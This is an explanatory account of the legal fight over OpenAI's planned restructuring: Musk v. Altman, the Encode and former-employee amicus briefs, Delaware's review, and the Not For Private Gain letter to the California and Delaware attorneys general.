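# The Not For Private Gain campaign, Musk v. Altman and the amicus briefs against OpenAI's restructuring

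## OpenAI's structure and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end that charity's control of its business. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, was already suing it. Over the next few months, the advocacy group Encode offered the judge in Musk's case a brief opposing the plan, as did a group of twelve former OpenAI employees. Not For Private Gain, an open letter sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in the same period, also opposed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the charity would stay in control, and it adopted a revised plan that October. Musk's case went to trial and failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

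### From charity to capped-profit company

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a research organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said backers had committed $1 billion. It received much less than that in its early years, when cash donations totalled $137 million according to OpenAI (2024), in addition to computing credits and discounts.

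A corporation's certificate (or articles) of incorporation sets out its legal purpose. OpenAI gave California's charity registry a copy of its 2015 certificate with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to open-source it "when applicable". The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Another clause irrevocably dedicated its property to these purposes, so if OpenAI ever closed, any remaining assets would have to go to another charity or to a government.

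OpenAI amended its articles in April 2020 to adopt the better-known wording of its purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted and relied on the 2020 wording, while Musk relied on the 2015 text, which included a line about open source.

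Between those two versions, in 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short list of principles for pursuing its mission. In it, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned", and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

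By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors would give. It created a subsidiary that could take investment, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion.

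The nonprofit's board had the legal power to govern the new company, which is what "nonprofit control" means in the later dispute. OpenAI also had investors and employees sign agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. These agreements gave the Charter, on its face a statement of policy, some contractual force. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Musk had left the board in February 2018 and had no formal role in the new company.

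### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan, called the restructuring in this account, to turn the for-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's reason was again the need to raise money. It said that investors wanted conventional equity and that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

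A PBC is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explained that section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC to balance the public benefit, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the interests of shareholders. Section 365(a) makes this balancing the directors' duty.

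In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who run a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". If a safety problem called for delaying a lucrative product by six months, a charity's board could order the delay because the mission requires it. A public benefit corporation's board could order it too, since the statute doesn't oblige it to maximise profit, but it would have to weigh the shareholders' loss against the public benefit.

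The bigger change is in who can sue if the directors get that balance wrong. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) pointed to section 365(b), under which the public benefit provisions do not give a PBC director "any duty to any person on account of any interest" in the stated benefit. A member of the public therefore cannot sue the directors for neglecting it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, as Not for Private Gain noted, but most of them want a return. The nonprofit would also have been a shareholder, though OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for its stake.

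These are default rules, and a company can write stronger duties into its certificate, as Not for Private Gain acknowledged in a follow-up letter. Much therefore depended on text that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI had also not said whether it would keep the profit caps or the Charter's promise to assist a safer project. It formed a PBC in October 2025 on revised terms, which it outlined in *Our structure*.

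### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a California state court in San Francisco, ten months before OpenAI published its plan. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit and would keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. There was no single signed contract. Musk pieced the agreement together from the certificate of incorporation and from emails, including an exchange in which Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and Musk replied "Agree on all".

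He alleged that OpenAI broke this agreement by licensing its GPT-4 model exclusively to Microsoft, keeping the model's design secret, and giving Microsoft a seat on the nonprofit's board. (OpenAI says Microsoft had only a nonvoting observer on the board, for less than a year.) His five claims were breach of contract, promissory estoppel (holding people to a promise that someone else reasonably relied on), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition, and a demand for an accounting of how OpenAI had used the donations.

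Musk asked the court to make OpenAI keep its research public and to stop it from using the charity's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman or Microsoft. He wanted money back and said he would give any damages to charity. He also asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would put it outside Microsoft's licence, since the licence covered only technology short of AGI.

He dropped that case and started again in federal court on 5 August 2024. The new case is *Musk v. Altman*, No. 4:24-cv-04722, often called *Musk v. OpenAI*, and it went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California. The federal *Complaint* (2024) listed fifteen claims, among them racketeering and false advertising, and its story was less about a broken agreement than about deceit, "Altman's long con". Four claims matter most for what followed:

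- **Implied contract.** The parties' dealings created a binding agreement even though nobody signed one.
- **Fraud.** Altman and Brockman won Musk's money and support with promises they did not intend to keep.
- **Unjust enrichment.** The defendants kept benefits that they ought in fairness to give up, whether or not a contract existed.
- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk gave money for a particular charitable purpose, and OpenAI used it for something else. This was not a separate item among the fifteen claims of August 2024, but it was central to the case by March 2025.

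Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020, though Fortune (2025) put the total at around $45 million and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* gives $38 million. OpenAI said only that Musk supplied less than a third of its $137 million in cash donations, which would mean less than about $46 million.

In the federal complaint, Musk asked the court to strip the defendants of their "ill-gotten gains". In November 2024, he moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an action until the case has gone to trial. He asked the judge to block, among other things, OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit enterprise, and this motion drew in outsiders. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to question his motives.

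### Who can enforce a charity's purpose?

A company's shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duties, but a charity such as OpenAI, Inc. has no shareholders, and its beneficiary, humanity, is not in a position to sue. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing those duties. Not for Private Gain cited *Oberly* for this rule in Delaware and, for California, a statute giving the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts. The attorneys general with authority over OpenAI were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters and assets.

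Anyone else who wants to sue must show standing, a legal right to bring that claim. This is hard for donors because they no longer own the money they gave. Musk needed to show that he had attached enforceable conditions to his gifts.

The parties used the term "charitable trust" in two senses. In the broad sense, everything a charity owns is held in trust for its purpose. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) used this sense to argue that California's attorney general had a duty to protect all of OpenAI, Inc.'s assets. Musk claimed more narrowly that his own donations had created a trust on specific terms. According to Fortune, the judge treated this as the question that might decide the whole case. The evidence was thin. Courthouse News reported that she found no contract or gift document setting out terms, only a series of emails. OpenAI disputed that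 this trust existed and described the donations as "indirect".

So Musk could well lose for lack of standing even if the plan violated OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Musk tried to get around this by adding Bonta, who clearly could object, to the case as a fellow plaintiff (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He also applied for relator status, which is permission to sue in the attorney general's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025.

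### How outsiders could be heard

An *amicus curiae*, or "friend of the court", is someone outside a case who submits a brief to help the judge decide it. An amicus does not need standing, but in this case it needed the judge's permission, called leave to file. Encode cited earlier decisions to show that granting leave is entirely up to the judge, that courts are generally liberal in granting it, and that the classic role of an amicus is to assist in a case of general public interest. An amicus cannot add claims or ask for a remedy of its own, and the judge can ignore the brief.

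A brief's usefulness depends on what the judge is deciding at the time. On a motion for a preliminary injunction, the judge assesses from the evidence whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether the plaintiff will meanwhile suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The judge also compares the hardship to each side and, where the order would affect people outside the case, considers the public interest. A group claiming to speak for the public can naturally address that last factor. Courthouse News quoted the judge as saying that the plaintiff carries a "high burden".

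When a defendant files a motion to dismiss, the judge decides only whether the complaint would state a valid legal claim if everything in it were true. The judge does not weigh the evidence or consider the public interest, so a claim too weak for an injunction can easily survive. New facts from an amicus are less likely to help at this stage, because the judge is mostly confined to what the plaintiff has alleged.

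The three interventions came in this order:

- **27 December 2024:** Encode asked for leave to file an amicus brief (the Encode brief) supporting the part of Musk's injunction motion directed at the restructuring. OpenAI published its plan the same day.
- **11 April 2025:** Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked for leave to file a brief (the employees' brief) supporting Musk's opposition to the motions to dismiss.
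- **Later in April 2025:** The signatories of Not For Private Gain (the open letter) wrote to Bonta and Jennings, outside the lawsuit altogether.

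## The two briefs offered to the court, December 2024 to May 2025

### Encode's argument for an injunction

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe and responsible AI, had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. It told the court that it had over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Its lawyers, including Tyler Whitmer of the firm Raines Feldman Littrell, stated that no party's counsel had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it.

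Musk's injunction motion asked the judge to stop four things: agreements by investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit enterprise, and deals with companies in which a defendant had a financial interest. Encode wrote in the title of its brief that it supported only "the part of" the motion aimed at the restructuring. Encode therefore took no position on the antitrust complaints, which were largely about harm to xAI.

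Musk and his co-plaintiffs consented to the filing. OpenAI and Microsoft did not, nor did the defendants Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had been an observer on OpenAI's board. Law360's list of case documents also includes an opposition to Encode filed by Microsoft.

Encode first argued that the safety of advanced AI was plainly a matter of public interest, one of the factors in the injunction test. It quoted a statement, signed by Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode added that the judge did not have to believe in that risk, because AI was already causing problems such as disinformation and algorithmic bias. It also cited polls, including a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. The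 polls are decent evidence that people worry about AI, but they have no bearing on whether a nonprofit would develop it more safely.

Encode relied on a difference in directors' duties. The charity's directors owed theirs to humanity, while a PBC's directors would only have to balance the public benefit against other interests. Encode also named two safeguards that could disappear: the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, and a power to wipe out investors' stakes. In an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI itself published two weeks before the brief, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

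Encode somewhat overstated the problem with the Charter. It asked how a company required to seek a return for investors could legally stop competing. But PBC directors are allowed to put the public benefit first in a particular case, and OpenAI could have written the promise to stop competing into the new company's certificate of incorporation. Encode's point about equity is harder to answer, because a nonprofit that merely held shares in the PBC would have no obvious way to cancel everyone else's shares.

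Encode's last argument was against OpenAI's plan to compensate the nonprofit with shares, as if the nonprofit were selling an ordinary asset. Encode argued that control over the development of AGI was itself a charitable asset that no payment could replace. It relied on OpenAI's warning to investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and on Altman's statement that AGI would be built "exactly once". If both statements were true, Encode reasoned, money was poor compensation for giving up control of how AGI is built. Encode (2024) made the same argument in a press release two days later.

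OpenAI was badly placed to reject this by arguing that AGI is just a very valuable product and that financial advisers could put a price on control, as they regularly do for buyers of companies. To make that argument, it would have had to contradict its own forecasts.

Encode's arguments all concerned the public interest, which was only one of the things Musk had to establish. Encode did not try to show that he was likely to win or that his donations had created a trust.

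### Delaware's brief

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, submitted her own amicus brief within days, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January. She had begun reviewing OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024 (Delaware News, 2025), well before OpenAI published them and before Musk asked for an injunction.

Jennings took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction. Her purpose was to tell the court that a review was under way and that she had not reached any conclusions. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her account of what the review covered:

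- whether the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets would be lost or impaired
- whether the for-profit company would keep to that purpose, if the nonprofit remained affiliated with it
- whether OpenAI's directors were meeting their fiduciary duties
- whether the deal was "entirely fair", where that test applied, in both its price and the process for reaching it

If the answers were unsatisfactory, she could ask OpenAI to change the terms or seek an injunction herself. Although she was formally neutral, she was also telling the judge that someone with undoubted authority was already looking at the problem. The forum post raised the possibility that she was signalling who should make the decision.

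Musk seems to have read it that way too. He welcomed the investigation but complained that Delaware was late, according to Law360's *United States Weighs In As Musk Responds To Delaware's Interest* (2025). He also argued that Delaware could not protect his own interests, those of xAI, or those of Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined him as a plaintiff. Yet he had relied on the attorneys general in his own argument for an injunction. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2026) quoted him as saying that the plan did not have "proper approvals" from California and Delaware and that the judge should block it in their absence. These positions are consistent if Musk thought approval was necessary but not sufficient, but they show that much of his public-interest argument overlapped with the attorneys general's responsibilities.

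Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted leave for both the Encode brief and Delaware's, according to the same forum post. Its pseudonymous author is not a lawyer but was working from the court docket.

### The ruling of 4 March 2025

At a three-hour hearing on 4 February, Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably deny the injunction and criticised Musk's filings as vague and broad. She also said that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

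She ruled a month later, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Three of Musk's requests failed fairly clearly. His evidence that OpenAI had organised a boycott of xAI was mostly newspaper articles, and xAI had raised over $11 billion anyway. Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board before Musk complained about overlapping directors. Neither Musk nor Zilis had standing to sue on OpenAI's behalf over self-dealing, because they were no longer members of the nonprofit.

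The decision on the request to stop the restructuring was much closer. Musk relied on emails such as one from September 2017, in which he told his co-founders he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of donations solicited on these terms. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself, and there was no contract or gift document. She called his likelihood of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

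She then considered the rest of the legal test on the assumption that a trust existed. Preventing a breach would then be in the public interest, and the balance of hardship would favour Musk, since Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intention of enriching themselves through OpenAI. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes significant and irreparable harm. But she observed in a footnote that Musk's offer to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion, made the week after the hearing, undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

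The law professor Joseph Grundfest took these remarks to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the court needed more evidence (quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*, 2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the main obstacle was Musk's standing, and that the judge had gone out of her way to signal that the claim could have merit if someone with standing brought it.

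*A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* disputes Lovely's reading, and the text of the order mostly supports the post. In another footnote, the judge found that Musk, as someone who might have created a trust, had sufficient standing for the purposes of the motion. She could not yet decide the factual question of whether the early emails had created one. Her comments on the public interest also depended on the answer. They were encouraging for opponents of the restructuring, but she did not find it unlawful.

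Gonzalez Rogers mentioned neither the Encode brief nor Delaware's in the order. She based her discussion of the public interest on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and on the use of tax-deductible donations. The Encode brief may have influenced her, but she did not discuss its central argument, that nonprofit control makes AI safer.

The judge did offer Musk an early trial. Because of the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could cause, she was prepared to try the charitable-trust claim in autumn 2025, possibly with the related contract claims, if the rest of the case was put on hold. She thought the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Michael Dorff, a business law specialist at UCLA, called the ruling "a big win for Musk" because the pending claim would make it harder for OpenAI to move quickly.

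### The former employees' brief

The twelve former employees filed their request on 11 April, while the judge was considering the motions to dismiss. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them as Todor Markov, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rosemary Campbell, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger, William Saunders, Neil Chowdhury, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) or policy.

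Lawrence Lessig, who filed the motion for the former employees, also signed the open letter later that month, Fortune reported. Eugene Volokh, another well-known law professor, apparently helped him. A commenter on *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief*, an online discussion of the filing, noticed on the docket that Volokh had entered an appearance for the group. Volokh seems to have been local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the court who works with one from elsewhere.

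The employees agreed with Encode that the nonprofit should keep control, and they also described how OpenAI's leaders had talked about that control to staff. They said that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit, and they recalled a company-wide meeting around the end of 2020 where Altman stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). The structure particularly attracted people who cared about safety. The employees also cited Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate and argued that a PBC would lack the existing control mechanisms, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Like Encode, they thought the Charter's promise to assist a safer project was at risk.

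This is useful evidence of what OpenAI told the people it hired. It is weaker evidence of what the whole workforce believed, since people who join to work on safety probably pay more attention to governance than most of their colleagues. A promise can also strongly influence an employee's choice of job without becoming a condition on a donor's gift.

Markov added a much more personal three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. Markov inferred that Altman was probably also lying about other important matters, including his commitment to the Charter. He had come to see the Charter as "a smoke screen" used to "attract and retain idealistic talent" without really restraining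 OpenAI's pursuit of AGI, and the plan to restructure had strengthened that view.

Catching someone in a lie is a good reason to trust them less, but it doesn't establish that Altman was insincere about the Charter from the start. He might have believed in its principles in 2018 and found them inconvenient six years later, once many billions of dollars were at stake. Markov's interests are mixed. He worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

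OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC San Diego, that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. The company added that it was adopting the structure used by Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, and by Musk's xAI. But xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported from state records. The former employees had objected that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would vanish. The comparison didn't address that objection, because neither Anthropic nor xAI had ever had a controlling charity.

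### The order of 1 May 2025

Gonzalez Rogers decided the motions to dismiss without a hearing. She considered only the claims chosen for the early phase of the case and left the others on hold. In Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), these claims by Musk survived:

| Claim | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Breach of implied contract | Altman, OpenAI |
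| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Fraud | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI |
| Constructive fraud (misleading someone in breach of a relationship of trust) | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI |
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI |
| Interference with contract | Microsoft |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft |

The claim for breach of an express contract failed because the emails did not amount to one. A false-advertising claim under California law also failed, partly because Musk had helped write the statements he said had misled him. The judge dismissed the racketeering claims but gave him a chance to rewrite them. She also dismissed the claims he and Zilis had brought on behalf of the nonprofit, for the same lack of standing she had found in March. Musk could still sue over promises made to him.

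OpenAI had argued that the fraud claim was too late because a 2019 email from Altman about the new for-profit entity had started a three-year time limit. The judge said that the email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the company at the centre of the alleged promises, and that she could not settle the question on the existing record. Musk eventually lost at trial because he had sued too late.

In a footnote, the judge denied the former employees leave to file their proposed brief. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she needed to resolve. In the same footnote she refused OpenAI's request to take notice of documents from Musk's earlier state court lawsuit, which she also found unhelpful, so she doesn't appear to have singled out the employees.

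### Why did only one of the two groups get leave?

The judge never compared the two briefs, so any explanation is an inference. Commentators suggested several in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

One was that Encode might have had everybody's consent. That is wrong, since OpenAI and Microsoft both refused it.

Another explanation was that Encode offered a perspective while the employees offered facts. On this view, the employees were trying to get around the rules of evidence by recounting meetings, memos and promises in a brief, when Musk could have called them as witnesses. This fits the judge's wording, and it is a good reason not to treat an amicus brief as testimony. But the briefs overlapped. Encode's also contained facts, including opinion polls and Altman's text message, and the employees also argued that nonprofit control served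 the public. The same commentator claimed that without the parties' consent a court admits only a "unique legal perspective". That is stricter than the law Encode cited, which gives judges broad discretion.

The best-supported explanation is that the groups addressed different motions. When Encode filed, the judge had to consider the public interest, so its brief was relevant. By April she was ruling on the motions to dismiss and already had to assume that Musk's allegations were true, so support for them from twelve people could not change the outcome. Her reference to the issues needed to resolve "the instant motions", meaning those before her, also points to this. It remains possible that she would have rejected the employees' brief at the earlier stage too, or Encode's in April.

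Better timing might not have helped the employees much. The injunction depended on what Altman and Brockman had promised Musk, mostly between 2015 and 2017. The Charter dates from 2018, and the meeting the employees described took place almost three years after Musk left the board. Their evidence was more relevant to whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose, a question the attorneys general could pursue without proving any promise to Musk.

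## The April 2025 open letter and how its case differed from Musk's

The organisers sent the open letter to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April 2025, six days after the former employees asked to file their brief, and published it on 23 April. Its main authors were Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. Hedley, a lawyer, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Gandhi was Encode's political director. Whitmer ran the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and had signed Encode's brief as its lawyer in December.

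Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the letter. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, several law professors and, counting Hedley, ten people who had worked at OpenAI. The group also sent it to the nonprofit's board.

### OpenAI's purpose and the Oberly test

Not for Private Gain starts from OpenAI's articles, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It argues that building AGI is only one way of pursuing that purpose, and quotes Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this reading, a structure that attracts more investment could help OpenAI build AGI faster and still damage its purpose.

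Courts in both states interpret articles of incorporation much as they interpret contracts. Delaware's courts follow the plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only when the text is ambiguous, while California's are somewhat readier to consider it. This helps explain why the letter quotes so many old remarks by Altman and Brockman, which were a fallback in case someone found the articles unclear. Remarks in podcasts and interviews are weaker evidence of a legal text's meaning than drafts or board minutes, but the signatories had no access to those.

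The open letter also relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that a charity's directors have a special duty to its goals. The court also held that an action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. Such a transaction does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. On this reading, OpenAI could not defend the restructuring just by showing that independent directors had agreed to a fair price.

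*Oberly* supplies a test, though, and the signatories still had to show that OpenAI's plan failed it. They argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and could not drop it under the kind of pressure the standard was meant to withstand. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

### Six safeguards

To show what the charity would lose, the signatories drew up a table of six safeguards. Altman had described the first five to the US Senate in 2023, and the sixth came from the Charter. All six were in place in April 2025. The table gave these forecasts for the restructuring:

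- **Profit ranks below the charitable purpose:** no.
- **Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce:** no.
- **Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest:** "rumored no", because of reports that investors had made their money conditional on removing it.
- **Most directors are independent:** unknown.
- **AGI belongs to the nonprofit:** "no by default", since OpenAI had not said who would own it.
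- **OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project and assist it:** unknown.

Only the first two losses were definite, and both followed directly from ending nonprofit control. The other four entries mostly reflected how little OpenAI had disclosed, which is a good reason for a regulator to ask questions but a weaker reason to block a deal. The signatories did reply on the promise to assist a safer project, writing that even if the new company adopted it, the company could easily abandon it later for reasons unrelated to the mission.

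The profit cap was probably worth less than the letter implied. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers noted evidence that the cap was "north of $250 billion", an amount investors had to receive before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. The signatories feared a "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders, but that would happen only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, as its leaders had often predicted it would.

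### Could any price make up for losing control?

Encode had already told the court that control of AGI was priceless. The signatories gave this argument a firmer legal basis by citing *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a California case on using charitable contributions only for the purposes they were received for. They thought the nonprofit's planned work on health care, education and science might be valuable but served a different purpose. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

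The signatories also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case, *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, and the state's attorney general sued to stop the sale. By their account, the court found that even a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays to gain control, would be inadequate. The case gave Bonta and Jennings an example of an attorney general opposing a charity's sale of control even at a high price. The decision does not bind courts in California or Delaware, and the signatories called it only "instructive". But control of the company is arguably more closely tied to the charity's purpose at OpenAI than at Hershey, because OpenAI's charity exists to influence the technology its company builds, while a school can teach children without owning a chocolate company.

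The letter also objected that the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving up control. OpenAI had described the deal as exchanging the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares in the PBC, but the nonprofit already owned that interest. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, contrasted the letter with a petition focused on getting fair market value, which came from a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups.

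"No price" is probably too strong as a general claim. Obsolete suggested an exception for a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding limits on advanced AI. Such a nonprofit might do more good than one that controlled a single company, because rivals could overtake a company that slowed down for safety. The signatories accepted that money could buy influence over AGI in principle, but thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. Their case against OpenAI's actual plan was stronger, since OpenAI had not proposed to spend the money on AI safety.

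### Competitive advantage

OpenAI's main reason for the restructuring was that its rivals could offer investors and staff conventional shares. The signatories replied that beating those rivals to AGI would help the mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI getting there first. They doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had cut back safety testing, had not given a safety team the promised 20% of its computing power, and had lobbied against regulation while supporting it in public. They also argued that the restructuring would remove nonprofit control, the feature that most distinguished OpenAI from its competitors. If the worry was that a Chinese company would reach AGI first, they wrote, OpenAI could assist another American company.

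The list of failures is also a problem for the letter's argument, because they all happened while the nonprofit was in control. The signatories answered in a note that the remedy for broken commitments is to enforce them. That is reasonable, but it means the existing structure was valuable mainly because an attorney general might later use it to enforce those commitments.

OpenAI could also have pointed to its Charter, which says that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." A nonprofit with full control of a company that cannot afford to compete would have little influence over AGI. The signatories' best answer is that OpenAI had not explained why raising money required it to end nonprofit control. Investors wanted a simpler capital structure, and OpenAI's complaint was largely about the unfamiliar profit caps. Its decision the following month to leave the nonprofit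 in control suggests that it could simplify its capital structure without ending that control.

### Requests to the attorneys general

The signatories gave Bonta and Jennings thirteen questions to investigate, including which alternatives the board had considered, what had changed since Altman praised the old structure in 2023, whether any director would receive shares, and who could take action if the PBC did something clearly harmful to humanity.

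Not For Private Gain then asked the attorneys general to stop the planned restructuring and preserve the six safeguards. It also asked for changes to the nonprofit, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. Any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision should be removed, and a majority of the board should have no personal interest in the for-profit company. The board should also have enough expertise, staff and information to supervise a business valued at $300 billion. The letter suggested that an independent body might oversee the changes. Encode, by contrast, had asked the court only for a temporary halt to the restructuring.

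### What the letter took from the lawsuit

The signatories stayed out of *Musk v. Altman* but drew on its court filings. Not for Private Gain took OpenAI's reasons for restructuring from the answer and counterclaims the company had filed on 9 April. It quoted the point about conventional shares and the disclosure that some investors could get their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. The lawsuit had pushed OpenAI to explain itself in more detail, and the signatories could hold it to that explanation. Their link to the 2020 articles also leads to a copy in the court file.

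The signatories cited an email that Altman had sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which they took from an exhibit to Musk's complaint. In it, Altman proposed a project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Musk's case used early emails like this as evidence of promises to him, while the signatories used this one to show why the founders had chosen a nonprofit. Their argument did not depend on Musk being the recipient.

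The open letter cited the employees' brief in a note to support its point that OpenAI had repeatedly benefited from its charitable structure. A few days later, Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, but the attorneys general could still read it.

### The people in common

Five of the twelve former employees behind the brief also signed the letter: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. The other seven, including Todor Markov, did not. Four former OpenAI researchers signed only the letter: Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar.

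Lawrence Lessig, the employees' lawyer, also signed the letter, but Eugene Volokh did not. Volokh confirmed in Reason (2025) that he had been local counsel on the employees' brief.

The connection with Encode was closer. Two of the letter's three main authors, Gandhi and Whitmer, had worked for or represented Encode, and Nathan Calvin of Encode also signed. Encode's brief had already cited *Oberly* and made most of the same legal points. The letter reads largely as a longer version of that brief, rewritten for officials who could act on it.

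### Four cases against one plan

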